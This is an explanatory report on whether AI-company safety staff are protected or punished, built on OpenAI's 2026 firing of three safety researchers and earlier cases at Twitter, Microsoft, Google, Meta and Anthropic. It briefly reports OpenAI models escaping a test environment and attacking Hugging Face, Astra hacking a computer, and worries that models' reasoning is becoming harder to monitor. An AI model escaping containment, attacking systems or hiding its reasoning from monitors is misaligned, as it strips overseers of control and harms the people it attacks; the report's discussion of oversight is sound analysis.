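OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about eight weeks after it announced that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers replied that they had been doing their jobs, which included talking to outside experts.

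Retaliation means punishing an employee for raising a concern, whatever reason the company gives. Outsiders can rarely tell it from ordinary discipline because the company has most of the evidence. OpenAI has published none of its evidence in this case. If the researchers' accounts are accurate, OpenAI's procedure was poor, but that isn't enough to show that it wanted to punish them for their views on safety.

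### What the three researchers worked on

Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. If a model writes out a harmful plan, people or software may be able to stop it. The paper's title calls this opportunity "fragile", since companies could build models whose reasoning nobody can read.

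Korbak and colleagues describe their jobs in the letter they wrote after the firings. Korbak investigated why the reasoning of models like Astra had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for severe risks, when OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers. At OpenAI he tested models for misalignment, took part in the Hugging Face investigation, and tried to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable.

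Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In the summer of 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for pacing.

### What the researchers say happened

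The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later, the three fired employees posted their letter and gave separate accounts on X. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) quote them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
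|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details of what he had said or when | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still taking shape |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, removed sensitive details from documents, and kept his managers informed |
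| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She once had permission, had asked for the access to end, opened a message by accident, and reported it within minutes |

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Wang said she had needed access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. She said the IT department failed to disconnect it when she no longer needed it, and that her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own.

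The three also denied being the source for a 1 September article in *The Information*, an accusation OpenAI had not made publicly. The article was about a technique behind Astra that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. They wrote that they did not know who the source was, and that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours inside OpenAI about a memo to the board, but nobody at the company had ever raised this with them.

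They ended the letter with three recommendations. They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and not to use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. They also wanted OpenAI and its competitors to avoid any development that makes models harder to monitor, for as long as safety depends on monitoring. And they asked OpenAI to reaffirm that employees could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

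### What OpenAI says happened

OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required, according to a statement Forlini quotes. On 9 October it added that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, though it isn't clear whether each of them did so or whether this counts all three together.

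OpenAI also denied retaliating, and Chan quotes its statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader had already told staff, in a memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and OpenAI said publicly that it did too.

OpenAI's account is plausible. A company that builds models capable of advanced hacking has good reason to control who learns how they work, and a researcher can misjudge in good faith which details are harmless. Several small breaches can also justify a dismissal that one would not.

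But OpenAI has been unclear about what part METR played. It didn't link the firings to METR when it spoke to Forlini, but it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the problem. Korbak says the METR work was the only reason he heard. OpenAI may have found other violations without telling him, but then he couldn't have answered them.

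### Leopold Aschenbrenner's firing in 2024

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over confidential information before. In spring 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent some time on safety. Silicon UK reported that the firings followed an internal investigation into alleged leaks, and that it was unclear what information was involved. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* speculated that the leak concerned Q*, a secret reasoning project, partly because it matched the researchers' expertise.

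Aschenbrenner later gave a different account. He said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing a sensitive detail. He said this was normal at OpenAI at the time.

He connected his firing to a memo about how OpenAI protected its algorithmic secrets and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He was worried about espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party, and shared the memo with the board after a major security incident. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* quotes his claim that he "got an official HR warning" for doing so. He also said HR had called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

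Aschenbrenner said that before OpenAI fired him, it questioned him about his views on safety, the superalignment team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done when the board removed Sam Altman. He said OpenAI then told him that it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of the memo. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, it is stronger evidence of retaliation than anything public about the 2026 firings. He had raised a specific concern with the board, which oversees OpenAI's executives, and the company gave him a warning for it. The questions about loyalty also seem to have little to do with a document he sent to three researchers, though investigators might have had another leak in mind. But most of this comes from Aschenbrenner, who had an obvious interest in how people saw his firing. A copy of the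 warning would be very useful, because it should show whether OpenAI objected to his telling the board at all or only to something in the memo.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni don't describe a comparable warning in their letter. Balesni blamed the firings on their concern for safety, but he didn't name a decision they had tried to change. They thought senior people supported Balesni's negotiations with other companies. They mainly complain that OpenAI punished them for working closely with outsiders. That could be retaliation if OpenAI disliked what the outsiders were finding out, but it could also be a genuine dispute about what the three were allowed to share.

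### Why these cases are hard to judge

Most employees can avoid trouble by not discussing their work with outsiders, but safety researchers often have to discuss theirs. Suppose an evaluator asks why OpenAI's software failed to detect that an AI agent was misbehaving. A useful answer might include confidential details, such as the name of an internal tool, the length of a test or a description of an unreleased model. Refusing to answer would make the investigation worse, and checking every sentence with a lawyer would make it very slow.

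The rules may also change while people are working. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was "without precedent" and that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along. Someone could share a detail a few days before a new policy prohibits it.

The company has the messages, access records and policies. It may keep them private to protect employees or its own secrets, or because of a possible court case, so its silence is about equally likely whether or not the firings were fair. METR should know what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. It had little to gain from arguing publicly with a company whose permission it needs to examine models.

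### Tests for retaliation

An investigator with access to the records could start testing OpenAI's explanation by checking whether a clear rule existed before the researchers acted. OpenAI says its policies were clear but does not appear to have published the relevant ones. The researchers write more often about "norms" than about rules. OpenAI may have had a strict written policy that managers routinely let people ignore during the investigation. In that case, the three broke a rule but had good reason to think they were allowed to. Wang's case is different because everyone knows not to read an executive's private email. Her case depends on whether she did it deliberately, which the access records and her request to the IT department should show fairly easily.

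The investigator would then ask how OpenAI treated other people who had done the same things. This is probably the most informative test, because it comes closest to showing whether the company would have kept an employee who shared the same details but had never pressed it on safety. No public information is available on this for either the 2024 or the 2026 firings, and nobody outside Google knows how it treated other employees who moved files as Margaret Mitchell did.

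The choice of whom to investigate also matters. Korbak, Balesni and Wang apparently heard three different reasons for being fired in the same week. OpenAI may have searched the messages of people who worked on monitoring to find the source of the article in *The Information*, and found other violations. Looking for the source would be a legitimate reason to search. But a company that searches its safety staff's records much more thoroughly than anyone else's will find more violations among them, even if they are no more careless than their colleagues. OpenAI could show how it chose whom to investigate and whether it disciplined anyone outside the safety teams.

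Critics have stressed timing most. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, notes that Altman promised outside evaluators better access on 12 September, that OpenAI's president signed an accord on working with them about two weeks later, and that the firings came two days after that. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, sees OpenAI promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for sharing it. But a promise to give evaluators approved access doesn't let every employee decide what to tell them. The dates also aren't clear evidence of retaliation, since a company that wanted to quietly punish people for helping METR would hardly choose the week of the accord. OpenAI also had time for an ordinary investigation, because METR had published its report in late August. Investigators would learn more from the date when OpenAI first knew about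 each violation. If it had known for months and acted only after an argument about safety, the firings would look much more like retaliation.

Written reasons are useful because they stop a company from changing its explanation later. Korbak says OpenAI gave him nothing in writing, and Balesni says he heard his reason on a call. OpenAI does not appear to have disputed either statement. Privacy is a fair reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't explain why a company wouldn't give them to the employee concerned. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three with its specific concerns and predicted that it wouldn't.

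Little is publicly known about whether the researchers had a chance to respond, and neither side has given a full account of the investigation. The researchers say nobody asked them about the rumoured memo, and Korbak couldn't have said much in reply to an accusation without details. But investigators may have interviewed them earlier about other matters. Aschenbrenner was interviewed before he was fired, although he says the interviews were partly about his loyalty.

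The last test is whether someone independent reviewed the decision. OpenAI has called its investigation thorough but does not seem to have said who carried it out or who approved the firings. An outside lawyer reporting to the board could compare the messages with the policies and publish a conclusion without revealing secrets. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which received the researchers' letter, could ask for such a review. As of early December 2026, the committee does not appear to have replied publicly, and none of the three people fired seems to have announced a legal claim, so a court may never see the evidence.

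These tests leave OpenAI's motive uncertain. The strongest criticism the public record supports is about procedure, and it rests mostly on the researchers' word. But a poor procedure can do damage even when the motive is innocent. If employees can't find out what their colleagues did wrong, the cautious ones will avoid outside evaluators altogether, as the three warned.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise to outside evaluators?

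Outsiders can check OpenAI's response to the letter's first recommendation more easily than the company's motives. On 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in doing so. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted time to fix any problems before the assessors published them. Later that month OpenAI signed a White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". The accord contained a weaker promise, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

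On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
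| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December, with access to a handful of models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's place on the list matters because the researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their firing to end its work with METR, and it did not. The four organisations will see things that outsiders usually can't. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff can read models' unedited reasoning and study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will give the board's Safety and Security Committee an uncensored version of its findings.

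But the access isn't like an employee's. Transluce calls it "not comparable", which is good evidence because it had just agreed to the terms and had no reason to make them sound worse. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything extra. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in November that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Evaluators who have to request documents need to know what to ask for, so they may miss an undocumented problem that an employee might come across in a conversation between colleagues.

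OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. These are reasonable points about a pilot. Transluce says it and OpenAI plan to do a second assessment with broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept the promise in the accord but not the one Altman made on 12 September. That seems right as of early December. Korbak was harsher, calling Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

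The agreements also come closest to a new public rule on how employees may talk to outsiders. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". According to NPR, OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to talk with Apollo's team. If anyone else contacts the team, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

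A rule like this might have protected Korbak, who would have known which conversations OpenAI had approved. It would help an employee much less if she had a worry that managers didn't want to hear. Unless she is on the approved list, she can't discuss it properly with Apollo's team until OpenAI knows that she has approached them.

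## Have internal advocates changed what companies did, and did success protect them?

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI publicly lost or removed internal advocates, so those cases are easy to find. Other advocates have persuaded a company to withdraw a feature or give up a contract, but these successes usually get less attention. Most of the changes they won were fairly cheap for the company, or outsiders were demanding them too, and success did little to protect the advocates.

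### Twitter's image-cropping software

In 2018 Twitter began using software to crop the photos in people's timelines. A model trained on records of where people look in pictures scored each part of a photo, and the software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 users posted examples in which it had cropped a picture of two people to show the one with lighter skin. Others complained that it focused on women's bodies instead of their faces.

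Twitter replied in October with *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). It said it had tested the software before launch by putting two faces in one picture and recording which one the model preferred. It reported finding no racial or gender bias after 200 trials for each pair of groups. But 200 trials are too few to detect a modest bias reliably. In about 95% of 200-trial tests, a model with no preference would pick a given group between 43% and 57% of the time.

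Two members of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team and a researcher from another group then ran a much larger test, described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They sorted photos of celebrities into groups of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they placed a random photo from one group beside a random photo from the other and noted which contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pair, which reduced the margin of error to about one percentage point.

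The table combines their result for white women and Black men with the figures in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). A model with no preference would pick each group half the time.

| Comparison | Group the model favoured | How often it picked that group |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
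| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The researchers suspected the model was responding to contrast. Light skin stands out against dark backgrounds, which many of the photos had. When they scored each photo separately instead of side by side, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They didn't think this excused the disparity, since a user whose face disappears from a picture is no better off if the background was the cause.

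They did not confirm the complaint about women's bodies. For men and women alike, at most three photos in 100 were cropped away from the head, usually to something like the number on a sports shirt.

Yee and colleagues argued that adjusting the model until the percentages were equal would not be enough, because people would still have no say in how they appeared. They recommended getting rid of this kind of cropping. Twitter agreed that cropping was "a decision best made by people". In March 2021 it began testing a version of its phone app that showed photos of standard shapes in full, and by May it had released it to everyone, along with an accurate preview of each post.

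Gizmodo (2022) slightly overstates the ethics team's influence when it credits the team with getting Twitter to stop using the algorithm. Twitter wrote only that it had reduced its dependence on the algorithm, and it had promised to do so in October 2020, before the team finished its study. The users who complained deserve much of the credit for that promise. But the researchers had collected their photos by November, four months before Twitter tested the new display, so they may well have influenced the design. They also gave the company a good argument against simply repairing the model.

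Twitter seems to have lost little by making the change. It had introduced cropping to keep photos a consistent size and fit more posts on the screen, and it gave up some of that. But users liked seeing whole photos, so the ethical choice was also popular. Twitter also let its researchers publish results that contradicted its earlier statement, whereas a few months before, Google's managers had been unwilling to let Timnit Gebru's paper be published.

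### The end of Twitter's ethics team

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. About a week later, the company dismissed all but one member of its ethics team, according to a member who lost her job. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, posted a picture showing she was locked out of her work email. Twitter had about 7,500 employees at the time, and internal emails suggested that around half would lose their jobs.

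Chowdhury later said that people misread the work of ethics teams as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was really scientific. The Berkman Klein Center (2023), a Harvard research centre where she was a fellow, quotes her remark. Musk's managers may have seen the team that way, but they also badly wanted to save money. Other companies were cutting research unrelated to ethics. VentureBeat reports that Meta laid off 11,000 people that month, including a 50-person team that worked on subjects such as chip design and more efficient machine learning.

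Cost-cutting explains why Twitter cut some teams but not why it cut this one almost completely. It also closed its human rights team, which investigated abuse of journalists and dissidents. The new management evidently thought such work was less necessary than most of what the company did. Nothing public suggests that management held the cropping study against the researchers. It may not have known about the study, and a good record protects a team only if the people choosing what to cut know about it and care.

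According to Fortune (2023), AI ethics teams were among the first things companies across the industry cut when they began to focus on efficiency. Google disputed a report that it was doing the same and said it was still investing in responsible AI.

### Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion recognition

Microsoft's Azure Face service let other companies build face analysis into their own products. One feature was supposed to infer a person's emotions from their expression, and others estimated age and gender. An employer could have used the emotion feature to mark down a job applicant who rarely smiled, even if she was only concentrating.

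On 21 June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire these features. Researchers it had worked with, inside and outside the company, had pointed out that experts don't agree on what an emotion is. They also doubted that expressions matched feelings in the same way across regions, groups of people and uses. New customers lost access that day, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using the features. Microsoft also began requiring customers to apply before they could use its software to recognise individual faces.

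Fortune (2022) reports that Microsoft withdrew the features because a new version of its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI, required it. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the standard and checks that Microsoft's internal AI projects follow it, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*. A product manager who disliked the decision would have had to argue against a company-wide rule. The ethics and society team, whose warning about Bing Image Creator led to disputed changes the same year, had no such rule to cite.

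Outsiders had pushed in the same direction. Academics and activists had criticised this kind of software for years, according to Jordan News' *Microsoft plans to eliminate face analysis tools in push for 'responsible AI'* (2022), and legislators in the United States and Europe were debating facial recognition. But no general law forced Microsoft to act when it did. The European Union's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, which has exceptions for medical and safety uses, took effect only in February 2025.

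The withdrawal was also narrower than some headlines suggested. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* notes that the promise to retire emotion recognition covered only the Azure Face service. Microsoft promised to analyze its other systems carefully, which is a much weaker commitment. It also kept some of the features in accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, which describes people and objects to users with impaired vision. Microsoft does not appear to have said how much revenue it gave up, and the sum was probably small for a company of its size.

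Four months after the announcement, Microsoft moved most of its ethics and society team to other jobs, while the Office of Responsible AI expanded. The office also handled legal and policy questions, so Microsoft would have needed someone to do much of the office's work even if managers had lost interest in ethics. It isn't publicly known whether the ethics and society team contributed to the decision on emotion recognition, but any contribution it made didn't prevent the reassignments.

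### Google employees and Project Maven

Google's best-known internal protest over AI came mostly from employees who did not work on ethics. In 2017 the company joined Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google said its software was for non-offensive uses, but the employees worried that the military could use it to help choose targets.

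In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and promise never to build technology for war. They had no study like the one at Twitter. They objected on moral grounds and also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire. About a dozen employees resigned in protest.

In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A few days later it published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would still work with the military in other areas.

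Giving up the contract cost Google little, because it was tiny by the company's standards, but the pledge turned out to be more expensive. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the certifications it needed.

Two years later a similar number of employees signed the petition for Gebru and didn't get her back. The Maven protesters had some advantages. Google still had to decide whether to renew a contract, so it could give them what they wanted without reversing a decision or admitting that a named executive had been wrong. Some of their colleagues were also already leaving, and engineers with AI skills were hard to replace at the time.

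The victory did not last. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise the protest, left Google in July 2019. She had accused the company of retaliating against her for organising a later walkout over sexual harassment. Google denied retaliating. In May 2024 about 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts, with no visible result. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but doesn't rule out weapons.

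Google kept at least the published pledge for more than six years, so the protesters won something substantial. But executives could withdraw it, and by 2025 the conditions that had made it attractive were gone and other AI companies were seeking military work.

### Did safety staff make OpenAI pause training in August 2026?

OpenAI gave up much more when it paused training. Voss (2026) writes in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that the company stopped its largest reinforcement learning run after researchers rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI has confirmed that it paused training and held back its largest run, but the order of events was more complicated than Voss describes.

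| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face |
| After the attack | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, including some for Astra |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the pause and says its largest run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large run it had paused |
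| 1 September | OpenAI announces that it believes Astra meets the "Critical" threshold |

OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence and announced its firm conclusion only after it had restarted the large run. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and the early findings about Astra as reasons for the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, a few days before the 7 August announcement, staff told a security conference that OpenAI was slowing its testing while it improved security.

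Voss adds that business customers lost access to OpenAI's models in the middle of tasks. This is probably wrong, because Astra had not been released and OpenAI said that work on its customer products was continuing.

The pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any AI development over safety, Fortune reports. The company lost time and also had to pay for much closer monitoring of its models. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model would take about 20% as much compute as the model itself uses.

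The slowdown also came at an awkward time for OpenAI. Liu (2026), in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays reports that investors were disappointed with the company's growth. Its revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and its rival Anthropic had earned more than $11.5 billion. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the delay would affect later ones.

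Liu also quotes sceptics online who thought the pause could be marketing, or an excuse for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders can't entirely rule this out, but OpenAI's later tests support its explanation. The company reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer running it. That ability is reason enough for a company to be careful with a model, especially a few weeks after its other models had attacked another business.

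It is harder to know whether safety staff caused the pause. They produced the evidence about Astra, and hundreds of employees signed the petition for pacing that summer. But OpenAI hasn't said that any team pressed for a pause. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, presented the pause to reporters and seems to have supported it. US lawmakers were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. After the attack, OpenAI's leaders might have stopped training even if nobody below them had asked.

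OpenAI's safety framework probably mattered too, because it committed the company to pausing development at the "Critical" level until it had better safeguards. Testers didn't have to persuade executives that pausing was a good idea in general. Once the evidence pointed to that level, executives would have had to break a published rule to continue without pausing.

The new procedures may give staff more lasting power than the pause itself did. OpenAI's monitoring software is supposed to alert safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the training run or test immediately. This is a strong form of gatekeeping authority because the run stops unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often staff have used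 it.

None of this gave safety researchers much job security. About six weeks after OpenAI announced the pause, the press reported that the company had fired the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The three had worked on the problems that led the company to slow down. OpenAI denies firing them over safety, and nothing public connects their dismissal to the pause.

### Meta's Responsible AI team

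In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to the AI infrastructure group. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. Microsoft had made the same case for integration that spring.

It is hard to find a product decision that this team clearly changed. The best candidate is a system for housing advertisements. Meta's software chose which users saw an advertisement partly by predicting who would respond, and the US Justice Department alleged that this led to discrimination. Meta settled the case in June 2022. In January 2023 it introduced the system, which compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with everyone the advertiser wanted to reach, then adjusts who sees it next to reduce differences by sex and estimated race.

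Meta's responsible-AI staff seem to have helped design the system, but the settlement required Meta to build something of this kind, so the government had most of the leverage. Researchers can still influence how well a company carries out a legal duty, and a weaker system might have satisfied the lawyers. But showing that the staff made the system better would require knowing what Meta would have built without them. Meta broke up the team ten months after the system began running.

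A later case at Meta shows that formal sign-off can fail to stop harmful rules. Voss recounts that leaked documents from August 2025 showed the company's rules allowing chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Reuters reported at the time that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had its chief ethicist. Perhaps somebody on the old team would have objected. Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them.

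### Anthropic, and the limits of what outsiders can see

Anthropic made an even more expensive decision in 2026, when it refused to let the US military use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with it. According to Voss, a federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful on 28 August, though a second case was still pending.

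This shows that an AI company can accept a large loss for a principle. It isn't good evidence that internal advocates have leverage, because Anthropic's leaders decided to refuse themselves, and nobody is known to have persuaded them.

Anthropic's leaders also decided in February 2026 to weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company must take as its models become more capable. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, cited competition and the need for flexibility. As with Google's pledge on weapons, executives could loosen the commitment without firing anyone or closing a team.

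Anthropic did not pause when OpenAI did. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. If that is true, its safety staff may have had a great deal of influence earlier, when engineers were designing the training environments, and outsiders would not have seen any argument. But Anthropic may also have overrated its safeguards. It too had disclosed security incidents during testing that summer.

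There doesn't seem to be a public case from 2025 or 2026 in which safety staff at Google DeepMind or xAI, Musk's AI company, forced an expensive change. This is weak evidence that the staff lacked influence, since neither company has much reason to publicise an internal disagreement that ended well.

### Did past success predict survival?

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Case | Cost to the company | Formal authority | Sponsor | Outside pressure | Later events |
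|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, cropping | Low | None known | Managers who left after the sale | Complaints from users | Layoff of nearly the whole team after 18 months |
| Microsoft, emotion recognition | Probably low | Company-wide standard | President and chief technology officer | Critics and legislators | Survival of the Office of Responsible AI |
| Google, Project Maven | Low at first, then higher | None | None known | Press and academics | Departure of an organiser in 2019, end of the pledge in 2025 |
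| Meta, housing advertisements | Unclear | Legal settlement | Unclear | Justice Department | Dissolution of the team after 10 months |
| OpenAI, training pause | High | Safety framework | Apparently the chief scientist | Attack on Hugging Face, lawmakers | Dismissal of three safety researchers within two months |

Success did not predict survival in these five cases. Only Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI clearly kept its position, and five cases are too few to estimate how much success helps. The advocates' contribution also varied from case to case. Twitter's researchers probably made a real difference to a decision the company was already leaning towards, whereas OpenAI might have paused anyway.

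Winning may help so little because executives decide whether to keep a team based on what it will do for them next year, and a problem it has already solved doesn't count for much. Twitter no longer needed anyone to study its cropping software once it had mostly stopped cropping. An expensive victory can even hurt a team if the managers who paid for it are still around.

The kind of power advocates need seems to depend on how much the company would lose by making a change. Twitter's researchers and Google's protesters had no formal authority, and their companies had little to lose by granting their first requests. OpenAI had a lot to lose by pausing from the start, and its testers could point to a written threshold and an attack that everyone had just seen. All of these cases involved outside pressure, so they can't show what insiders would achieve without it.

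Written rules help preserve what internal advocates win, but only if someone has the job of applying them. Google's weapons pledge and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard were both company policies that executives could rewrite. Microsoft also had an office that checked projects against its standard and would have noticed if a product team ignored it. The engineers who won Google's pledge went back to their ordinary jobs and had no formal say when the company dropped the pledge in 2025.

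## What leverage do advocates have once they leave or go public?

An advocate who resigns loses access to the company's models and to the meetings where people decide about the next launch, but she should be free to tell outsiders what she thinks. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign away that freedom.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company. Equity "vests" once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and at most companies she then keeps it whatever she says about the company after leaving. OpenAI instead asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Willison quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who exposed the agreement in Vox, explaining that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement,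 could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Gizmodo reports that some people had only a week to decide.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI, and he wanted to stay free to criticise it. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say, and that media attention scared him a bit. He also still had to keep the company's secrets, as he had promised when he joined.

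Kokotajlo seems to have been the first to refuse to sign. That mattered because the agreement was itself secret, so people who signed it couldn't warn the next person to leave. Piper's first article appeared on 17 May, the same day Jan Leike published his complaints about how the superalignment team had been treated. The next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by the provision. He said he hadn't known about it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Piper then obtained company documents, some of which set out OpenAI's power to take equity back and reportedly carried Altman's signature. He may not have read that part before signing, but he had the chance to.

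Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the ban on criticising the company, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. OpenAI could still have punished critics by excluding them from the sales it organised for staff shares, which were the main way to turn the equity into money. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI had promised former employees the same access to those sales as current employees.

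Outside pressure worked here. Altman said the company had already spent about a month fixing its paperwork, but it was still using the old terms on 29 April. It wrote to former employees only after the articles were published.

The pressure probably worked so quickly because OpenAI had little to lose by giving in. If it had never used the threat, dropping it meant losing little except its critics' silence. The evidence was also unusually clear, because anyone could read the contract, while outsiders could argue endlessly about what 20% of OpenAI's compute meant. And every employee had a personal stake, because the company could have made the same threat to each of them when they left. Altman had reason to worry about their reaction, since six months earlier his staff had reversed a decision by threatening to leave together. A complaint about alignment research doesn't affect every employee's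 savings, so the episode is weak evidence that similar pressure could delay a model.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven signed as current or former employees of OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and two as current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six of them stayed anonymous, and four of those still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because those laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, while governments had not yet regulated many of the risks of AI. They asked companies to make four commitments:

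1. Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that people had already earned.
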